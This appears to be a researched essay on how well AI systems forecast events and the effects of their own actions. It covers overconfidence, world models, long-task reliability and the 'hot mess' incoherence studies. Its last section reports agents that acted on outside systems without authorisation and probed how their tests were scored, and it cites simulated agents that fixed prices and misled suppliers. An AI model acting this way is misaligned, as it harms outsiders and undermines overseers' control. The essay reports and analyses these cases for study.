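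AI forecasters may have caught up with superforecasters by doing more research. De Neufville (2026), a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen, argues in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that AI forecasters' judgement is generally worse than people's, but that they can do research in half an hour that would take him a week. Preseen's system, for example, read Ethiopian election results in Amharic to answer one question. An AI forecaster can also look for records of similar cases where a person would guess. If de Neufville is right, AI systems may lose this advantage on questions where there is little to read.

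### Where AI forecasters still fail

AI forecasters are sometimes too confident. They may misuse probabilities, miss connections that a person would see, or treat an open question as already answered. Under logarithmic scoring, a bot that gives a 99% chance to something that doesn't happen loses about 230 points more than one that gives it 90%. Averaged over 99 questions, that difference is 2.3 points a question, which is more than the professionals' whole lead in spring 2026. Some developers therefore stop their bots from giving probabilities close to 0% or 100%.

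AI forecasts of the distant future remain almost untested. The questions in the Metaculus Cup resolve within about four months. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at the AI company Mantic, believes people are still better at forecasting years ahead, but good AI forecasters haven't existed long enough to check. The council's question about how many people will live below its dam in 50 years is far outside the range of these contests.

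Progress in AI itself has also been difficult to predict. The Astral Codex Ten post *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that top human and AI forecasters have underestimated it every year. In summer 2026, for example, they gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous mathematics problems, that year. Even good forecasters should sometimes be wrong about events they consider unlikely, and errors about different AI abilities tend to occur together. Still, the usual method of starting from past rates and adjusting slightly may work badly when change keeps accelerating.

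AI systems' weakness at conditional forecasts, such as how likely a flood is if the council builds a dam, matters more for decisions. When the Forecasting Research Institute tested this in about late 2025, the systems did significantly worse than on ordinary questions. People at the institute told Alexander that they expected gradual improvement but thought AI was still behind top superforecasters.

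Even a perfect conditional forecast may not show the council what a dam would do, because towns tend to build dams on rivers that flood.

| River | Share of towns with a dam | Chance of a flood with a dam | Chance of a flood without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wild | 80% | 30% | 60% |
| Calm | 20% | 5% | 10% |

A dam halves the risk on either kind of river. But if we know only that a town has a dam, its chance of flooding is 0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 5% = 25%. For a town without one, it is 0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 10% = 20%. Both forecasts are right, but the difference between them doesn't measure a dam's effect on flooding.

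The solution is to make separate forecasts for each kind of river and compare towns of the same kind. With ten yes-or-no factors there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, which is too many for a panel of people but feasible for an AI system. At least one company already does something similar. The method still fails if the forecaster leaves out an important factor, and in real life nobody sees what would have happened without the dam. Researchers at the institute are therefore using Freeciv, a computer strategy game, because they can reload a saved game, change one decision and measure the result.

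### From forecasts to decisions

In a trial with 991 participants, cited by Metaculus, access to an assistant based on GPT-4 Turbo improved people's forecasting accuracy by 24 to 28%. The participants did not act on their forecasts.

Trials in business come closer to testing decisions, because researchers can randomly choose who gets AI and compare the companies' results. *Generative AI Use in Entrepreneurship* (2026), a review, cites a field experiment in Kenya by Otis and colleagues, *The uneven impact of generative artificial intelligence on entrepreneurial performance*. An uneven effect would make sense, since owners have to judge which suggestions suit their business and then pay to carry them out. An average over all owners could hide large gains for some and losses for others.

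Trading contests test what happens when AI systems act on their own predictions. In Alpha Arena, eight leading models competed in four two-week contests, starting each one with $10,000 apiece. Bloomberg's *AI bots auditioning for Wall Street trading are mostly losing money* reports that they made a profit in only six of the 32 results and lost about a third of the money overall. The organiser said they traded too often, mistimed their trades and chose the wrong amounts to invest. Even a trader who correctly gives a share a 55% chance of rising can ruin herself by borrowing too much to buy it.

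Some AI forecasters have made money. FutureSearch's fund on a prediction market was up 6% on its initial $100,000 after about three months, and one of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months. But famous cases, whether successes or failures, are unrepresentative, so these two are weak evidence of how often good forecasts lead to good bets.

A better forecast also has no effect unless it changes what someone does. The town's barriers cost 10 to put up and a flood costs 100, so the council should use them whenever the chance of a flood is above 10%. If a better forecaster raises its estimate from 30% to 60%, the council puts up the barriers either way. Raising the estimate from 5% to 15% is a smaller correction, but it gives the council reason to put up barriers it would otherwise have left down, which could prevent a flood.

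De Neufville thinks that a single probability is rarely enough for a decision, because people also need to know why something is likely and what would make it less likely. AI could help by answering questions faster and for less money. Superforecasters may charge more than $10,000 and take a week, while FutureSearch takes ten minutes and costs a few dollars. A council could therefore get forecasts for 50 flood schemes instead of three. It would then have to correct for the optimizer's curse, which is the tendency of the option with the best forecast to turn out worse than predicted.

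Harford points out that people also learn from making forecasts. When experts and decision-makers work through possible futures together, they may understand their options better even if their forecast is poor. A council that gets its probabilities from a machine could have better forecasts but less idea of what to do when the river behaves unexpectedly.

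## Do more capable AI systems foresee the effects of their own actions?

More capable AI systems can finish longer tasks, but they are not reliably better at predicting the effects of their own actions. The best AI forecasters are about as accurate as the best people on questions about the news. But in tests from late 2025 and 2026, models of every size overestimated how often they would succeed at a task, and most did no better when researchers let them first try their moves in an exact copy of the environment.

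An AI agent that acts through tools over many steps is part of what it has to predict. This makes its task harder in one respect than forecasting the news, where the forecaster's answer doesn't change the event. Suppose a town asks an agent to stop its flood-warning system from giving false alarms. The agent must predict how the software and the residents will respond to each change. It must also predict its own later behaviour, such as whether it will remember at step 40 to restore a setting it changed at step 3. And it must notice side effects that the town wants to avoid but thought too obvious to mention. For example, raising the water level that triggers the alarm will stop most false alarms, but it will also give people less time to leave before a real flood.

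### Trying a move before making it

Language models don't directly learn to predict the effects of their actions. *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?* (2026) points out that ordinary training teaches a model to predict which text comes next, whereas an agent needs to predict what will happen after an action. A model can produce a plausible sequence without having learned how actions change things, as *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes. For example, "installation complete" often follows a command to install a program, but it is the wrong prediction if the disk is full.

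Some developers therefore train world models, which predict what an agent will observe next from a record of what has happened so far and a proposed action. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), by the Qwen Team, describes two such models trained on more than 10 million records of agents using search engines, phones, code and other tools. They predicted the results of actions better than the leading general-purpose models. The team built the test itself, so the size of the lead is uncertain, but the result suggests that even very capable general-purpose models have considerable room to improve at this skill. Training a model to predict results also improved its later performance on seven tests of agents. Another system, *MLE-World* (2026), predicts what a machine-learning program will output, which helps an agent decide which programs are worth running.

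There is also a theoretical reason to expect more capable systems to have better foresight. The Qwen Team cites a proof by Richens and colleagues that any agent able to handle a broad enough range of tasks must have learned a world model. But a world model that is good enough for most tasks can still be wrong about a rare side effect, and an agent may not use the model's predictions well.

*Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (Qian, Acikgoz et al., 2026) tested how well agents use predictions by giving them perfect ones. Nine models that can process images had to cross a frozen lake without falling in, find their way through a building, control a robot arm and push boxes onto targets. Before each move, an agent could try it in a copy of the environment and see exactly what would happen.

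Letting agents simulate moves before acting helped very little. Average success rose for two models, from 47% to 48% for GPT-5 and from 41% to 43% for GPT-5-mini. It fell for six, including a drop from 35% to 27% for Llama 4 Maverick, and stayed the same for one. When Qian and colleagues required agents to simulate every move first, results were even worse. Agents repeatedly planned the same step, misread what the simulation showed, or used it only to confirm their first idea instead of comparing several.

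By Good's theorem, a good decision-maker shouldn't expect to do worse with free, accurate information. The information wasn't entirely free here, because each simulated move used up one of a limited number of turns, as a real move did. That may explain part of the loss, especially when simulation was compulsory. But when it was optional, agents could have skipped any simulation that wasn't worth a turn, so many of them were also poor judges of when to look ahead.

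More capable models did not consistently use the simulator more often. GPT-5 used it in 21% of the tasks and the smaller GPT-5-mini in 61%, while Llama 4 Maverick used it almost every time and did worse. GPT-5 may have skipped it because it could often predict the result unaided. On the frozen lake task, GPT-5 used the simulator in about a fifth of its attempts, and its success rate rose from 77% to 89%. This is weak evidence that capable models make better use of foresight when they have it, but Qian and colleagues tested no Claude or Gemini models and nothing newer than GPT-5, which came out in 2025.

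### Does an agent know what it can do?

One of the most important consequences for an agent to predict is whether it will succeed at its task. If it is likely to fail halfway through rebuilding a flood-warning system, for example, it would do better to leave the system alone and ask for help.

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked models to estimate their chance of solving each of 1,140 short programming tasks, and separately had them do the tasks. Every model was overconfident. Overconfidence fell steadily from the least to the most capable Claude model, but the GPT and Llama models showed no such trend. Most models were better than chance at telling the tasks they would solve from those they wouldn't, but only the Claude models seemed to improve at this with capability.

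The researchers then tested whether this affected the models' decisions. They offered each model nine programming contracts in a row, paying $1 for success and charging $1 for failure. They chose the contracts so that the model could do about half of them. Accepting every contract would earn nothing on average, while a model that knew exactly which ones it could do would earn an average of 50 cents per contract offered.

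GPT-4.1 kept accepting nearly as many contracts after repeated failures, and its average profit stayed near zero. Claude 3.5 Sonnet cut its acceptances to about half by the fifth contract and made money, although it became no better at telling which tasks it could do. A model that already has some ability to tell this can make a profit just by accepting fewer contracts. For example, if it accepts only the half of the contracts it is most confident about, and succeeds at 60% of those, it earns 0.5 × (0.6 − 0.4) = 10 cents per contract offered.

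All the models chose fairly rationally given their own estimates of success, but those estimates were too high, so the models did worse than they could have. Barkan and colleagues had to switch off the models' hidden reasoning in these two experiments, because a model could otherwise have solved the task before giving its estimate. But in a third experiment, on longer programming tasks, models that reasoned first predicted their success no better than models that didn't. The Claude Sonnet models also became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o, the weakest of the ten, became substantially less so.

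Newer models have the same problem. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had three models attempt 100 difficult programming tasks. A second agent, built on the same model, estimated the chance of success before the work began and again after seeing the result. The last two columns of the table show how often this agent would give a higher estimate to a random success than to a random failure. Guessing would give 50%.

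| Model | Tasks solved | Average estimate after seeing the work | Discrimination before the work | Discrimination after seeing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 62% | 58% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 53% | 51% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 64% | 55% |

Agents seemed slightly worse at telling successes from failures after seeing the finished work, although with 100 tasks the differences could be due to chance. Kaddour and colleagues suspect that plausible code distracts the agent from how hard the task is. In one case, an agent gave a tidy one-line change an 85% chance of being correct, but the change failed. Another agent, told to look for bugs, noticed that a different part of the program would cancel the change, and gave it 25%. As with myside bias in people, it matters whether the reviewer looks for evidence against the answer.

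The reviewing agents could read the code but not run it, so an agent that tests its own work should do better than they did. Recalibration can also remove overconfidence. After Platt scaling, the correction many developers apply to AI forecasters, GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates matched its success rate almost exactly. But this correction doesn't change the order of the estimates, so it doesn't help identify which jobs the model will fail.

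*Blind Spots* (2026) compared small models with leading ones on tasks in a computer terminal and found that the larger models were less overconfident. GLM-5.2 overestimated its success rate by 13 percentage points, compared with 22 points for Tmax-9B and 38 for Qwen3.5-9B. The gap between the two small models was larger than the gap between Tmax-9B and GLM-5.2, so size can't be the whole explanation.

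A smaller gap doesn't necessarily mean better self-knowledge either. An agent that gives itself a 90% chance at everything will be 40 points overconfident if it succeeds half the time, but only 13 points if it succeeds 77% of the time. Its overconfidence shrinks because it has become better at the tasks, even though its predictions haven't changed. Discrimination is the better measure, and the evidence that capability improves it comes mostly from one family of models.

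Developers can also train this skill. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) describes rewarding a small model when its stated confidence matched what happened later. The model learned to recognise sooner which tasks it would fail, without getting worse at the tasks themselves. But in the main experiment it didn't learn to tell which of several attempts at the same task would fail. If attempts differ mostly by chance, an agent may have little evidence that one will fail until it has already made the mistake.

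### Running a business for months

Mistakes matter more when an agent has to deal with their consequences. *Vending-Bench* (2025), by Backlund and Petersson, tests how well agents run a simulated vending-machine business over a long period. Some agents did remarkably well, but every model had trouble doing so consistently. Failures typically began with a small misunderstanding, such as concluding too early that an order had arrived. The agent then kept pursuing irrelevant problems or gave up. Even the best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, failed this way in some runs. Most failures came well after the agent's memory was full, so running out of memory alone doesn't explain them.

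Those were early 2025 models, but a harder test from October 2026 also gave poor results. In *AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), five agents each managed 20 vending machines at five types of site for 180 simulated days. Four of the five did worse than a fixed set of rules for ordering stock. With these rules, as with the rule that beat the beer game players, there is no risk of losing track of an order or being distracted by a strange email. But one agent beat the rules, so the task isn't beyond current models.

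Measurements of task length show the same gap between what AI systems can do and what they do dependably. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, which its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines as the length of task, in the time a human expert would need, that the model completes with a given probability. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview has a horizon of at least 16 hours at a 50% success rate. At 80%, its horizon is about three hours, according to Blockchain.News' *Claude Mythos hits 3-hour METR horizon*.

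We would expect part of this drop if an agent were equally likely to make a mistake that ruins the task in every hour of work. An agent with a 50% chance of completing a 16-hour task would then have an 80% chance of completing a task of 16 × ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 ≈ 5.2 hours. The actual figure is lower, probably because tasks of the same length differ in difficulty, so the model fails some short ones too.

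A user may need a success rate much higher than 80%. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains that the horizons come from fitting a logistic curve to the probability of success against the logarithm of task length. A curve that passes through 50% at 16 hours and 80% at 3.1 hours reaches 99% at about four minutes. This is a rough extrapolation, because the data provide little evidence about such high success rates, and only 31 of the 228 tasks in METR's (2026) suite take eight hours or more. But it shows why a system that can do two days of skilled work may still be too unreliable to operate a floodgate safely for an afternoon.

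Reliability is also improving, since a three-hour horizon at 80% success is longer than most earlier models managed at 50%. But if the 80% horizon stays at about a fifth of the 50% horizon, the next doubling will widen the gap between them, adding 16 hours to the 50% horizon and only three to the 80% horizon. People will be tempted to give agents the longer tasks, about half of which will fail, and the agents' own estimates won't reliably identify which ones.

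### The hot mess hypothesis

An agent that behaves differently each time it attempts a task will find its own results hard to predict. The AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein (2023) suggested in *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment* that this problem gets worse with intelligence, because more intelligent agents tend to behave less coherently. He observed that people are the most intelligent animals, yet they often undermine their own plans. His view conflicts with many arguments about dangerous AI, which assume that a very intelligent machine would consistently pursue one goal.

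Sohl-Dickstein tested this by surveying scientists he knew who had done research in neuroscience, machine learning or both. Four of them listed 60 AI models, animals and other organisms, well-known people and human institutions. One group then ranked all 60 by intelligence, and a different group ranked them by coherence, meaning how well a single, consistent set of goals explained their behaviour. He didn't tell the participants his hypothesis. Among living creatures, organisations and AI models alike, those ranked more intelligent were ranked less coherent.

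Sohl-Dickstein called the survey a pilot and listed its weaknesses. It had only 14 participants, all with similar backgrounds, and measured their opinions, not anyone's behaviour. They largely agreed about intelligence but disagreed widely about coherence, perhaps because they understood the question differently. They may also have mistaken complicated behaviour for incoherent behaviour. A crow could be as coherent as a sea anemone but seem less so because we understand less of what it does.

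Even if the rankings are right, a less coherent agent can still achieve more. Sohl-Dickstein suggests thinking of effectiveness as capability multiplied by the share of it that the agent uses coherently. An agent with 100 units of capability that uses only 30% of them coherently then has an effectiveness of 30, compared with 8 for an agent with 10 units that uses 80%. In *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, a critic named Jakub argues that we should therefore ask how much a system influences its surroundings. Large companies waste effort in ways that a ten-person firm doesn't, but they also change the world more.

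In 2026, Sohl-Dickstein and others replaced opinions with measurements. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, gave a model the same question at least 30 times and divided its errors into bias and variance, much as statisticians do when they fit curves to different samples. If a model always chooses the same wrong answer, its error is all bias. If it chooses a different answer each time, much of its error is variance. They call variance's share of the total error-incoherence:

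error-incoherence = variance / (bias² + variance).

The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Qwen3 models of different sizes. The tasks included answering multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, fixing real software, and answering questions about AI safety. The researchers also trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface.

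The clearest result is that the longer models reasoned or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their errors that came from variance. This pattern remained when the researchers compared shorter and longer attempts at the same question, so it can't be explained by hard questions taking longer alone. The longer attempts were about as accurate as the shorter ones. Long reasoning may cause erratic answers, or a model may reason for longer once an attempt has started to go wrong.

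Larger Qwen3 models were more accurate on questions of every difficulty. Their errors also became more consistent with size on easy questions, but on the hardest questions variance made up a constant or growing share of the error, though the trend was noisy. In the step-by-step experiment, larger networks reduced bias faster than variance, which means they learned the right goal sooner than they learned to pursue it consistently.

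Telling models to reason for longer reduced error-incoherence slightly in most cases, but averaging several answers worked better. For example, if bias² is 0.1 and variance is 0.3, averaging ten independent answers cuts the variance to 0.03 and its share of the error from 75% to 23%. Hägele and colleagues point out that an agent acting in the world usually can't average its actions this way, because it can't undo an action and try again. Averaging can still help before the action is taken, such as when a council asks a model ten times where to build a dam and combines the answers.

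### What the measure leaves out

The most important objection is that error-incoherence isn't what most people mean by incoherence. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* describes a hypothetical model with very little variance and even less bias. It would rarely make a mistake, but it would count as highly incoherent because nearly all of its error would be variance. A broken model that always gave the same answer would count as perfectly coherent. Error-incoherence can also rise when bias and variance both fall. If bias² falls from 0.20 to 0.02 and variance falls from 0.20 to 0.08, total error falls by three quarters, but error-incoherence rises from 50% to 80%.

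The critique also argues that the paper was selective in its evidence about size, because larger models were at least as coherent as smaller ones in most of the experiments. It questions whether bias in these tests has anything to do with bad goals. A small network drifts away from the lowest point because it isn't good enough at the task, not because it is pursuing some other goal. So the experiments can't establish whether a far more capable system would consistently pursue the wrong goal.

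A reply from the paper's side accepted some of this criticism. It said the experiments measured only whether a model's errors are consistent between attempts, not how many errors it makes or whether its errors within one attempt are related. It also agreed that some of the writing overstated what the results imply for very capable systems. Anthropic's summary had described incoherence as "unpredictable, self-undermining behavior", which is much broader than what the researchers measured. The conference abstract used the term "incoherence", but the paper now uses the narrower term "error-incoherence".

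These objections don't undermine the finding about length, which matters most for foresight. An agent planning a long task has to predict what it will do at later steps. If those steps vary between attempts, it can't predict them reliably even if it understands the task perfectly. The evidence that greater intelligence increases this variation is weak. Models can now complete much longer tasks than they could in 2025, which would hardly be possible if their behaviour were becoming more erratic overall.

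### When agents go beyond their task

In 2026, agents from several laboratories acted on outside systems without authorisation during testing or training. There are at least three possible explanations: an agent may have failed to foresee the harm, foreseen it but given it no weight, or misunderstood its situation, for instance by mistaking a real system for part of an exercise.

Greater intelligence would help in only some of these cases. A more capable agent should be better at predicting damage and at recognising when a system is real. But as Bostrom argues, intelligence concerns an agent's means rather than its goals, so it needn't make the agent care about damage it already foresees.

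The published reports don't settle which explanation is right. METR investigated one of the incidents and reported in August 2026 that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how their test was scored. They may have considered the effects on outsiders but given them no weight, or they may never have considered them. Anthropic reported in July that its models had reached real organisations during tests that were set up wrongly. A faulty test makes a misunderstanding more likely and explains how an agent could reach an outside system, but it doesn't explain why the agent went ahead.

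Poor foresight is a less convincing explanation for some other misconduct. *CoffeeBench* (2026), which simulates a coffee economy, cites earlier business simulations in which agents fixed prices with competitors and misled suppliers. To mislead a supplier on purpose, an agent has to predict how the supplier will react to a false statement. These agents may have foreseen the effects and pursued profit regardless, or they may have treated the simulation as a game in which nobody could get hurt.

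Developers could tell these explanations apart with further tests in closed simulations. Before an agent acts, they could ask it how each option would affect other people, then compare its answer with what happens. They could also vary how clearly the instructions state which systems the agent may use and whom its actions would affect. If the agent correctly predicts the damage, understands that it has no permission and goes ahead anyway, improving its foresight won't stop it.
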